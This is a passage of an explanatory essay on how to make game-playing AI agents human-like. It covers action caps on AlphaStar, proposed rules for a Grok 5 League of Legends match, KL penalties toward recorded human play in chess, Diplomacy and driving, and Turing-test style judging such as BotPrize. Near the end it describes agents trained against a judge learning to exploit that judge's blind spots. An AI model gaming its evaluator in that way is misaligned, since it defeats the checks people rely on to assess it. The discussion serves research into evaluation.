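| Terran | Humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
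| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | Humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | Humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's peak action rate was lower than the human peak for every race, but its average was slightly higher once redundant actions were excluded. It also wasted fewer commands. As Terran, for example, it averaged 200 APM with redundant actions included, compared with 260 for humans. About 92% of its actions were effective, compared with 67% of theirs.

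The lower peaks are weaker evidence than they appear. The human maximum for Zerg is 4,166 effective actions a minute, or about 69 a second, which only a held-down key could plausibly produce. The count of effective actions therefore has some of the same problem as ordinary APM, and the published figures do not separate combat from the rest of the game. Korzekwa's observation that the agent's peaks on the ladder fell outside combat is more relevant, but it comes from a less careful look at the replays than the analysis of the December matches.

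The new AlphaStar was not clearly better than the best professionals. Vinyals and colleagues calculated a rating of 6,334 for TLO from his recent matches, while AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. They estimate a player's chance of winning as

P(win) ≈ Φ(rating difference / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By that formula, TLO would win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. The December version had beaten him 5–0, although he was not playing his usual race.

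The new caps are not the only possible cause of the difference. The later agents also had to handle all three races and several maps, and they came from a different training process. Comparing agents that differ only in their action limit would be a cleaner test, and DeepMind trained some of those too. The ladder result does show that an agent can reach a very high human level under limits that professionals accept, but a stronger optimizer might still find much better play under the same limits.

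### Better strategy as a legitimate advantage

Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional who advised the project, described AlphaStar as having the reflexes and speed of the best players but strategies and a style of its own. That style would be a defect in a sparring partner, but it may be the experiment's most interesting result for someone testing whether an agent can plan.

One test of whether an advantage is legitimate in this sense is whether a person could adopt it. DeepMind reported that some agents in training had learned to build more workers than a base would normally have, to strengthen their economy. Any player can try that, because it requires no unusual speed or accuracy. If it works for people as well, the agent has discovered something about the game. By contrast, a player could understand every command in AlphaStar's combat bursts against MaNa and still be unable to give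 them in time.

Some strategies fall between these cases, because a good plan for a fast player may be a bad plan for a slow one. In December, AlphaStar favoured an army of flying units and Stalkers, which are ground units that shoot from a distance. If such an army is strong only when the player can control each unit separately, choosing it is a correct strategic decision for AlphaStar, but a person who copied it would lose. Better caps reduce this problem if they apply during training, because the agent then has to plan around abilities that people also have.

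Mental abilities are harder to classify. Korzekwa groups keeping track of many things at once with speed, as an advantage that reveals little about an agent's decisions. But dividing attention well is a large part of playing StarCraft, and a coach might call it good judgement. A camera restricts an agent's attention somewhat but not its memory, so an agent that has seen an enemy base once may remember every building in it. Defenders of caps have to decide which mental limits they regard as handicaps and which as part of the skill they want to measure, and they can't settle this from the list of commands.

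### Musk's two rules for Grok 5

Elon Musk proposed a 2026 match in League of Legends, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The match would test a much shorter list of limits, with one rule for the camera and another for reaction time and click rate. GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* quotes his original post, which sets the second limit at "no faster than human". Sheep Esports reported this as average human ability, but Musk didn't specify which human he meant. The limit would be very different for the average player and the fastest professional.

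VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* reported that Musk also said Grok 5 could learn any game by reading the instructions and experimenting. T1, the reigning world champions, replied that they were ready. Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, offered to discuss the challenge, according to Sheep Esports.

The match has not taken place because Grok 5 has not been released. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave its expected launch as the first quarter of 2026. In September 2026, SpaceX was still releasing version 4.7, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). In early December, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reported that version 4.8 was in beta testing and that Musk had suggested in November that Grok 5 might need another two or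 three months.

Musk's camera rule would still exclude the large advantage of reading a game's data directly. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, October 2026) described an OpenAI model that finished the starting area of another online game in 40 minutes without dying. It read the data that the game's server sent over the network instead of looking at the screen. But the rule is less strict than it sounds, because a camera can record the whole monitor at a sharpness that a person with 20/20 vision has only near the centre of their gaze.

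The second rule does not limit precision. Many attacks in League of Legends miss unless the player aims them well, so a model could click at a human rate and hit far more often than a person would. Read literally, "click rate" also excludes key presses, which players use for most abilities. The rule also leaves open whether the limit applies to an average or to short bursts, which was the main difficulty with AlphaStar in December 2018.

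Neither rule limits how often the model may move its view around the map. Human players can do this very fast. *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に* (飯田, 2026) reports on a video in which Faker, T1's best-known player, switches the camera 20 times in seven seconds. A model could keep up that rate for a whole match and process much more of what each view shows. It could also record exactly when every opponent last used each ability and calculate when that ability would be available again.

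The rules also don't specify how one model would play as a team of five. Five separate copies might have to communicate as people do, by talking or marking places on the map. A single model controlling all five characters wouldn't need to communicate, and could start five attacks at the same instant while keeping each character within the human limits on reaction time and click rate.

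## The view that human-likeness means closeness to recorded human behaviour

A designer could add caps on precision, camera movement and coordination to Musk's two rules and still miss something. An alternative to listing limits is to train a model on recordings of people playing, so that it predicts what they do, and then penalize the agent according to how far its choices depart from those predictions. This would penalize inhumanly accurate aim even if nobody had thought to limit aim, because such aim is so rare in the recordings.

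This standard also applies to games with no physical speed or precision to cap. Even in chess, the strongest programs make moves that experts find hard to understand. Much of the evidence for this view comes from board games.

### Measuring the distance from human play

A model that predicts human choices can serve as a human reference policy τ for comparison with the agent's policy π. Researchers usually build it by imitation learning, in which they train a neural network to assign high probability to what people did in the situations they faced.

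The standard measure of how far one policy departs from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of taking an action and the human one, weighting each action by the agent's probability. The result is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If people take an action 1% of the time and the agent always takes it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. If people never take an action and the agent sometimes does, the divergence is infinite.

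The order of the two policies matters. D(π‖τ) is large when the agent does things that people rarely do, while D(τ‖π) is large when the agent fails to do things that people often do. If an agent plays exactly like a person half the time and uses a trick unknown to humans the other half, D(π‖τ) is infinite but D(τ‖π) is only log 2, or about 0.69. D(τ‖π) therefore does less to discourage inhuman tricks. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used both versions in different games and found that the choice between them mattered less than having some reasonable penalty.

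### The price of an unusual action

With the penalty added, the agent's objective becomes:

maximize E[r(a)] − λ D(π‖τ)

Here r(a) is the reward for action a, E[r(a)] is the average reward under the agent's policy, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play. The agent ignores the human data if λ is zero and copies the reference policy if λ is very large.

For a single decision with known rewards, the best policy is:

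π*(a) = τ(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it into the objective, which for any policy π then equals λ log Z − λ D(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

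Suppose people choosing between actions A and B pick B only 1% of the time, and B is worth 1 more than A. The table gives the agent's best policy at four values of λ.

| λ | Chance that the agent picks B | D(π‖τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

The agent still plays much like a person at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.1 it almost always chooses actions that people almost never take. The designer therefore has to choose λ carefully and account for the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

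The agent could always avoid the penalty by copying the reference policy, so its penalty never exceeds the reward it gains by departing from that policy. Its divergence is therefore at most that gain divided by λ. Jacob and colleagues prove a similar bound for games with several players. The bound limits the agent's overall departure from human play but does not rule out any particular action. Unlike a cap, which forbids everything beyond it, a penalty lets the agent do something unusual if the reward is high enough. A much stronger optimizer may find larger gains, so the penalty might not restrain it.

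The penalty also doesn't distinguish clever ideas from inhuman feats. AlphaStar's extra workers and its rapid control of individual soldiers would both be penalised if people rarely did the same, although defenders of caps object only to the rapid control. AlphaGo's move 37 also counts as unhumanlike if human-likeness means closeness to recorded play.

The behaviour that the penalty covers depends on the reference policy's inputs. Each command in a rapid burst may look ordinary by itself, and the burst becomes improbable only if those inputs include the timing of earlier commands.

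### Human data in AlphaStar

AlphaStar's training included a penalty of this kind. Vinyals and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. To find out what the human data contributed, they trained several agents that used it in different ways:

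| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation alone, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty added | 1,400 |
| The same, with statistics on human strategies added | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0, and the game's own "very easy" bot has 418. The agent without human data was weaker than an opponent meant for beginners. Reinforcement learning by itself added only 84 points to imitation, but it added 464 with the penalty. The strategy statistics in the last row describe what a player in a recorded game built, including the order of the first 20 units and buildings. In some training games, the agent earned extra reward for following such a plan.

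The penalty made the agent stronger because AlphaStar's optimizer was far from perfect. A perfect optimizer could only lose reward by accepting a penalty. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent skilled with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, because it has not yet learned to control them. Trial and error would therefore lead it to give up on aircraft too early. The penalty kept it trying things that people do. These results come from shortened training runs on one map with one race, so the gaps might be different in full training.

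The experiment measured playing strength. Vinyals and colleagues used the penalty to help the agent explore and keep its strategies diverse, not to make it human-like. On the online ladder, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of players after imitation alone and above 99.8% after full training. The penalty did not stop it from playing much better than most of the people it had learned from.

However, the human data may have kept AlphaStar from using advantages that nobody had capped. AlphaStar could select and target units more freely than people can, but Vinyals and colleagues write that it left this freedom unused "because of the human prior". This is plausible because the recordings would contain few such selections, so the imitation policy would make them improbable and the penalty would discourage the agent from learning them.

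The evidence for this explanation is thin. Vinyals and colleagues cite only TLO's statement about how the agent felt to play against. They do not report how often the agent used the extra abilities, or how often one trained without the penalty would have used them. The December 2018 version had also begun by imitating people, but it still had bursts of speed in combat.

### Chess engines weakened to human strength

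Chess is a clearer test of whether limiting an agent makes it human-like. Chess programs, called engines, look ahead through possible moves, and websites usually make them beatable by capping how far ahead they look. This cap can lower an engine's results to the level of a club player or a beginner.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) checked whether engines weakened in this way also choose the moves people make. They took positions from games on the website Lichess, grouped them by the players' ratings, and counted how often an engine chose the same move as the person. Fifteen versions of the engine Stockfish, each with a different search limit, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves.

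Every version of Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was the best at predicting even a fairly weak player, although it played far better than that player. If the cap had made Stockfish more human-like, the weaker versions should have been the best at predicting weaker players. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, did somewhat better than Stockfish, matching at most 46% of moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weakened Leela by using copies saved earlier in its training, but each copy predicted players of different levels about equally well. One copy matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

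McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained nine versions of a new model, Maia, on human games alone. Each version learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, from 1100 to 1900, and chose its moves without looking ahead. The best version matched the human move 52.9% of the time, and each version was most accurate for players near its own level. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela, an engine designed to win and therefore to avoid them. An engine and a person can therefore win equally often while making different moves and mistakes.

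Maia's match rate is 53%, but the other 47% of its moves may still be human-like. If people split 60–40 between two moves, even a perfect model of them will guess wrong 40% of the time. A model with a high match rate can also be stronger or weaker than the people it imitates. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia models seem to play better than the people they imitate when they always choose their most probable move, because individual players' mistakes average out. The strongest model falls hundreds of Elo points short of the players it imitates.

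### Adding search to a human model

One likely reason for that shortfall is that strong players look ahead. A network that picks a move without searching ahead can learn which moves look natural to a good player, but it may miss those the player found by calculation. Jacob and colleagues therefore combined the human model with search, in an approach they call piKL.

In chess and Go, the search method was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations, favouring moves that have high probability under its guiding policy or have worked well so far. This procedure approximately maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty for departing from that policy. If the policy comes from human games, the penalty pulls the search towards human play, and a single setting controls how strongly.

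With 50 simulated continuations per move, search raised Maia's match rate from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated 1100, and from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900. In professional Go, the rate rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. At some settings, the version with search beat the original model in more than 90% of games and also predicted human moves better. Jacob and colleagues did not test it against people, but the larger gain for stronger chess players, who probably plan more, supports their explanation.

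McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had instead found that search lowered Maia's match rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference in results to settings. In their own tests, a little optimization brought the model closer to human play, but loosening the anchor too far made its predictions worse. At the loosest setting, the match rate for players rated 1900 fell to 52.4%, below that of Maia alone.

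They also applied the penalty to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time, and they usually need one another's support to advance. The researchers used the no-press version, in which players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves. An agent that plays well against copies of itself may fail with people, because it expects them to cooperate in ways they don't.

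With λ = 0.1, the Diplomacy agent predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human orders less accurately but scored about 5% more than search without a penalty. Two agents trained by self-play matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

### Diplodocus against human players

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the penalty into reinforcement learning. During self-play, their agent, Diplodocus, treated each player as one of several types with different values of λ, from players who stay close to the human model to players who mostly pursue their own score. This trained it to expect opponents who play sensibly but still like people.

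Two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents then played a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, who knew an agent was present but not which player it was. Among participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with Elo ratings of 181 and 152. DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, ranked 32nd of 43 with a rating of −20. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too large to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much larger, but their training differed in more than the use of human data.

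Diplodocus may play less like a person than its training suggests. After the first turn, it chose its own orders with λ = 0.0001. A player's score in Diplomacy lies between 0 and 1. By the one-step formula, an order that raises the expected score by 0.01 has its probability multiplied by e¹⁰⁰ relative to the alternatives, which almost no human preference could outweigh. Bakhtin and colleagues found that one version of Diplodocus stayed good at predicting human orders throughout training, but they measured its network before search, not the orders it finally played. The tournament is better evidence that an accurate model of people helps an agent win among them than that the winning agent played like a person.

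They also found that starting from human data is not enough, because an agent that began by imitating human play and then trained without a penalty drifted away from it. The reference policy also has to stay fixed. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), a follow-up on the cooperative card game Hanabi, updates its model of human players in rounds but always measures the penalty against the original imitation policy, so that the agent does not drift from human conventions.

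The earlier example shows what would happen otherwise. With λ = 1, the agent picks B 2.7% of the time. If the designer then makes this policy the reference and trains again, the exponential factors multiply. After ten rounds in total, the agent picks B 99.6% of the time, exactly as if λ had been 0.1 from the start. Developers use the same kind of penalty when they train language models on human feedback, and *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) describes it as necessary there to keep the model anchored to a trusted reference.

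### Timing and resignation

A chess program could match human moves perfectly and still play each one instantly. Maia does not predict how long people think, so an agent can be close to Maia while moving at any speed. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a program called Allie on 91 million Lichess games to predict a player's next move, how long the player would think about it, and when the player would resign.

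Allie's most probable move matched the human move 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for Maia on the same positions. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70, although they tended to be too short. It resigned in 86% of the positions where people had resigned and in 0.1% of those where people had played on.

Allie also uses its predicted thinking time to decide how much to search, examining more continuations where a person would think longer. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 7,483 games on Lichess, split among four versions of Allie and Maia, against 2,412 people. They grouped the opponents by rating and compared each program's performance with the group's average rating. With adaptive search, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by 49 Elo points on average. Without search, the difference was 127 points, mostly because Allie played too weakly against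 the strongest players. Against those rated around 2500, it performed at only 2136 without search and at 2528 with adaptive search.

Searching the same amount on every move gave an average difference of 80 points, even though the total computation was equal, so it helped to search more on the moves where people think longer. But players complained that Allie blundered late in games and sometimes thought for a long time when only one move was reasonable. The overall correlation between Allie's thinking times and people's would not reveal such a fault.

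### Newer models and the limits of the record

Models have kept getting better at predicting human moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves on the positions used to test Allie. Maia-3 has less than a quarter as many parameters as Allie and does not search.

Researchers have also applied the approach to driving, where an agent trained only to arrive safely may adopt habits that other drivers don't expect. An earlier project, GIGAFLOW, addressed this with nine hand-tuned reward terms, which is much like writing a list of caps. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, replaced those terms with a simple reward for reaching the destination without crashing or leaving the road, plus a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy trained on as little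 as 30 minutes of human driving.

The agents drove in simulated traffic where the other vehicles repeated recorded human journeys. Without the penalty, the agents caused a collision in 2.1% of tests. With a reference policy based on 30 minutes of driving, they caused a collision in only 0.7% of tests, but left the road in 1.4% instead of 0.6%. The recorded vehicles could not react to the agent, so the test shows how well it fitted in with what people had already done, not how people would respond to it. The 30 minutes includes only the driving that the reference policy imitated. The simulator's roads, starting positions and destinations also came from recordings.

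Cornelisse and colleagues used D(τ‖π), which penalizes an agent for neglecting common human actions. *SPACeR* (2025), a similar method for driving, uses D(π‖τ), which directly penalizes actions that people rarely take. *SPACeR*'s reference policy sees the whole traffic scene, while the agent sees only part of it.

A reference policy is least reliable where recordings are scarce. Maia-3, for example, is less accurate for elite chess players, and *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tries to correct this with Stockfish. Maia-3 proposes 16 moves, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small network learns from human games how to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised the match rate from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, it made almost no difference. Maia-3's 16 proposals already included the elite player's move 99.7% of the time, so almost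 all its errors were in how it ranked them. The best players seem to choose among natural-looking moves partly by calculation, so an engine built to win can help predict which move they choose.

Carlson also found that many games at this level were not human play. Before any filtering, between 76% and 98% of the recorded moves from Lichess accounts rated above 3000 came from declared chess engines or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. Excluding these accounts left only 105 human players in that group for the main test. A reference policy trained on the unfiltered games would have learned mostly from such accounts, and an agent penalized for departing from it could have played like an engine and received little penalty.

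## The view that observers should decide what is human-like

People who played Allie on Lichess noticed odd pauses that the overall statistics on its thinking times would not reveal. Some researchers would make such observers the standard and call an agent human-like if people who watch it or play with it cannot tell it from a person. The designer then doesn't have to list human limits or decide which features of recorded play to compare. People often recognize inhuman play that they could not have described beforehand, so they may catch something no designer thought to cap.

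*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) gives an example from Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift, a turn-based game in which each player commands up to four soldiers. An AI had two soldiers left and its opponent had one. One of the AI's soldiers was blocking the other's shot, but the AI fired anyway, killed both its own soldier and the enemy, and won. People rarely do this, because they avoid harming their own side. A designer thinking about speed and aim would have no reason to forbid the move, but a spectator would probably find it strange.

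### The BotPrize contests

Philip Hingston, a computer scientist, turned this standard into a contest called the BotPrize. It adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) describes the first contest, held in 2008 with the first-person shooter Unreal Tournament 2004. Five judges, five other people and five bots played ten-minute matches, each with one judge, one person and one bot. Chat was off, and every character had the same appearance and a random name. The people played for a small cash prize, so they were trying to win rather than to seem human. Judges rated both opponents on a five-point scale that ended in "This player is human", and a player needed that rating from four of the five judges to pass.

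*A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) reports that no bot passed the test and only three of the five people did, but every person received a higher rating than every bot. The 2009 contest added unfamiliar weapons, including one that froze its target to the floor for 30 seconds, and people adapted to them easily. Each bot fooled one judge, but the people again received higher ratings than the bots.

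Judges and players said that bots shot very accurately, got stuck, forgot about opponents, seemed not to plan and were stubborn. They described people as aggressive, responsive to the situation and able to use the special weapons. Of these traits, designers usually cap only shooting accuracy.

From 2010, Hingston made judging part of the game. Each player carried a gun with one mode for shooting bots and another for shooting people. Choosing the right mode killed the target and earned 10 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary kill, while choosing the wrong one killed the shooter and deducted 10 points. The gun worked only once on each opponent, so players had a reason to look for clues before firing.

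In 2012, two bots passed the 50% mark needed to win the grand prize. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report in *BotPrize 2012 Champion* that players judged MirrorBot human 52.2% of the time and UT^2 51.9% of the time, while the next-best bot scored 36.0%. MirrorBot received only 23 judgments and UT^2 only 27, which works out to 12 and 14 verdicts of "human", so one fewer such verdict would have put either bot below 50%.

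A bigger problem is that players judged real people to be human only 40% of the time on average, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012). If judges can't recognize people, a bot that fools them may still play quite unlike a person.

UT^2's developers used caps and human recordings to convince the judges that the bot was human. They evolved its combat behaviour by selecting neural networks that fought well, but made its aim worse when the bot moved quickly or shot from a distance. Schrum told UT Austin News that a bot evolved only to eliminate enemies would develop perfect aim. UT^2 also replayed recorded human movements to explore or get unstuck, and pretended to play the judging game.

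Schrum added that people with a grudge will chase an opponent even when it hurts their chances, and that the team could mimic this. Yet judges in the earlier contests had listed stubbornness as a sign of a bot. MirrorBot imitated other players' behaviour, and its developer argues in *MirrorBot* that this made it seem more human. Imitation may have made the bot seem responsive, a trait earlier judges associated with people, whether or not it understood the situation any better.

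### Judging from video

Researchers can also show judges recordings, which lets many people assess the same behaviour. Hingston describes an early study by Laird and Duchi in which eight judges watched videos of the shooting game Quake. They correctly identified human players in 16 of 18 judgments but bots in only 27 of 48. In nearly all their mistakes, they took bots for people, whereas the BotPrize players of 2012 often took people for bots.

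In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) chose a narrower task, steering a character across a video-game map to a target. They trained two agents by reinforcement learning. Both received their own position and the target's direction and distance, and one also received a coarse image showing how far away nearby surfaces were. Sixty judges, in two groups of 30, each watched ten pairs of videos. Six pairs showed a person and one of the agents, and four showed the two agents.

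On average, judges picked the person 84% of the time against the agent with the image and 77% against the other agent. The majority was right about every pair that included a person, so a panel was more reliable than a typical judge. Judges also tended to find the agent with the image more human-like than the other agent, choosing it 78% of the time in the group that had compared it with people and 62% in the other group. Devlin and colleagues had matched the videos across the groups, and they suggest that what judges had already seen may have influenced their choices. If so, how human an agent looks could depend on what it appears beside.

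Devlin and colleagues also tested whether software could replace the judges. They trained six kinds of neural network to distinguish human from agent journeys, using recordings separate from those in the test. The networks classified 58% to 85% of the test journeys correctly. The two best used only the character's position, so they probably relied on different evidence than people watching a video would. But all six agreed poorly with the judges about which of two agents was more human-like. This is a serious weakness for a developer, who usually needs to know whether a new version of an agent is more human-like than the last.

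In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) used the same task to find out which cues judges rely on. They watched the two earlier agents and picked out three faults: sudden turns of the camera or character, frequent collisions with walls, and unexpectedly slow movement. They then trained a new agent with penalties for all three and gave it finer control over its steering. Separate groups of online workers judged six pairs of videos, with a person in one video of each pair and an agent in the other.

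| Agent compared with a person | Judges | Median share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Position data only | 50 | 83% |
| Position data and image | 50 | 83% |
| New agent with penalties | 92 | 50% |

The new agent passed, in the sense that the typical judge did no better than chance. However, all 92 judges saw the same six pairs of videos. More judges would make the verdict on those videos more reliable, but wouldn't show how the agent behaves elsewhere. The result also doesn't show whether the agent had learned to move like a person in general or had only lost three conspicuous faults.

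Judges most often explained their choices by how smoothly the character moved, how it responded to its surroundings and how purposeful it seemed. Some cited only a feeling. Judges who were usually right mentioned smoothness about as often as judges who were often wrong. The accurate judges tended to associate smooth movement with people, while the others more often treated it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. That expectation could lead judges to mistake a skilled human player for an AI, or a clumsy agent for a human.

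The judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were about as confident in judgments involving the new agent as in those involving the agent that had only position data, but they were right far less often. Experience with video games did not predict accuracy either. Milani and colleagues suspect that experience would matter more in a full game, since almost everyone knows what walking looks like.

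Judges also interpreted the question differently. It asked which character moved more like a human would in the real world, and one judge rejected a video because the character jumped from a height that would injure a real person. Another judge thought a character seemed human because it bumped into a wall, as players do when they look away for a moment. That judge was looking for signs of a human player rather than realistic movement, and credited an agent for a fault that the researchers had penalized.

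Short videos make rare behaviour easy to miss. The videos of the two earlier agents averaged about 8 and 15 seconds. Suppose an agent does something superhuman at one moment in every ten-minute match. A random 15-second clip has a 2.5% chance of including that moment, and the chance that at least one of six clips from separate matches does is about 14%. AlphaStar's fastest play in December 2018 came in short bursts during battles, so a judge who saw a few random clips could easily have missed the speed that helped it win.

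Judges who played against the agent would see more and could test how it reacts. But Milani and colleagues point to earlier research in which some people concentrated on winning and others on judging, which made the results unreliable. The same conflict might help explain why players in the 2012 BotPrize were so bad at recognizing people.

### How players identified AlphaStar

AlphaStar's anonymous games on the StarCraft ladder were an unplanned test of whether skilled opponents could tell an agent from a human in full-length matches. DeepMind had already capped AlphaStar's action rate. Some players still identified it, but Korzekwa found no clear case of anyone doing so during a match.

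One of them was Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his games. Near the end of a match he was winning, his opponent lifted its buildings off the ground and dropped workers into his base to attack his units. Lowko later saw in the replay that the opponent had used no control groups, the shortcuts that let a player select a set of units with one key. Korzekwa knew of nobody who plays at a high level without them. Control groups were also missing from the replays of other people who suspected they had played AlphaStar.

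AlphaStar did not need these shortcuts because its interface let it select any units directly. Their absence was therefore excellent evidence that the player was a machine, but poor evidence of an unfair advantage. A version of AlphaStar that pressed the keys unnecessarily would have been harder to identify and just as strong. Many of its other odd habits made it weaker, such as trapping itself in its own base with its buildings, crowding its army into dangerous bottlenecks and continuing to use tactics that were failing.

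Players also found evidence outside the matches. Three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. When players watched those accounts' replays, they saw actions that would be extremely difficult or impossible for a person. DeepMind then began regularly switching accounts to keep the agent hidden. The article does not specify the actions, so they may have been only selecting units without control groups. If some of them helped AlphaStar win, its opponents apparently missed them while playing.

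Some advantages would be hard to see even in a replay. An agent with a perfect memory, for example, may just seem to have good judgement. Observers are good at noticing strange behavior, but an advantage can be decisive without looking strange. Someone who wants a convincing sparring partner cares about whether the agent looks strange, while a tournament organizer would care more about hidden advantages, which an agent may have even if observers judge it to be human.

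### Training an agent against its judge

Once an agent is trained to satisfy a judge, the judge's blind spots matter more. Hingston suggested in 2010 that bots could evolve to seem human with the judging gun's verdicts as feedback. Devlin and colleagues advise against using their networks as a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed judge.

An ideal judge would be hard to exploit. Suppose the judge sees equal amounts of human and agent play and has to estimate the probability that a person produced some behaviour x. The best possible estimate is:

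D(x) = h(x) / (h(x) + a(x))

Here h(x) is how often people produce the behaviour and a(x) is how often the agent does. If the agent does something three times as often as people, the judge gives a player who does it a 25% chance of being human. The estimate is 50% for every behaviour only if the agent does everything exactly as often as people do. An ideal judge would therefore enforce the same closeness to human play as a perfect reference policy would.

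Real judges perceive only some of the agent's behaviour, and they know only the versions of the agent they have encountered. If the agent is rewarded both for winning and for seeming human, optimization favours whatever helps the agent win without making this particular judge suspicious. An advantage the judge cannot see goes unpenalized, just like an advantage that no cap covers.

Defenders of the observer standard can reply that judges can learn too. Świechowski and Ślęzak propose improving bots until a neural network mistakes them for people, then retraining the network. Their own network, trained on Tactical Troops matches, scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 means no errors in telling people from bots. An earlier model that used 20 summary statistics per match had scored 0.58. The new network also had far more matches to learn from, so its design may not explain all of the improvement. Because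 players take turns, reaction speed doesn't help identify the bots, which suggests that the network recognized them by their decisions. But it still failed to recognize 19% of the human players as human, and Świechowski and Ślęzak have yet to report what happens when bots train against it.

Retraining has to continue for as long as the agent keeps changing. With human judges, each round requires new verdicts, which Devlin and colleagues consider too expensive for ordinary machine learning. Milani and colleagues collected 552 verdicts to assess one agent on six pairs of videos, and paid their judges about $15 an hour. Live tests are harder to organize, because a judge and a human player have to be available at the same time. Software judges are much cheaper, but the networks in the navigation study were least reliable at comparing one agent with another, which retraining depends on.

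Judges could also have full replays and statistics, which would help them find brief bursts of speed and patterns that span many matches. But somebody has to choose the statistics, and *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) warns that task-specific measures, such as counts of collisions or the cost of detours, miss fine details of human-likeness. Replays also make it easier to find harmless giveaways, such as AlphaStar's missing control groups. An organizer who cares about fairness would have to ask judges whether the agent seemed human and also whether it did anything a person could not. Answering the second question takes expert knowledge of the game and hours with the replays, and the answer can still be uncertain, as Korzekwa's study of the December matches shows.

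## What happened to the advantage when caps were imposed

Judges and replays can show that an agent plays strangely, but to learn how a cap affects it, researchers have to impose or change one and compare the results. Under a cap, the agent's other advantages may grow, stay the same or lose value, and it may still beat people in any of these cases. To find out which happened, researchers would have to train agents with and without the cap and measure the abilities it doesn't limit. They have mostly reported who won, so readers have to infer what happened to the other advantages.

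### Capture the Flag agents with slower reactions

Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind first slowed their Capture the Flag agents after training, by interfering with the agents' firing so that successful tags took longer. The slowed agents then played a team of scripted bots of medium skill. They won as often as before with average responses as slow as 375 milliseconds, but at 448 milliseconds their win rate fell to 85%. Human players averaged 627 milliseconds for successful tags, so even the slowed agents were quicker than people. The bots were also too weak to make this a sensitive test, since an agent that wins nearly every game can lose a lot of skill before its results change.

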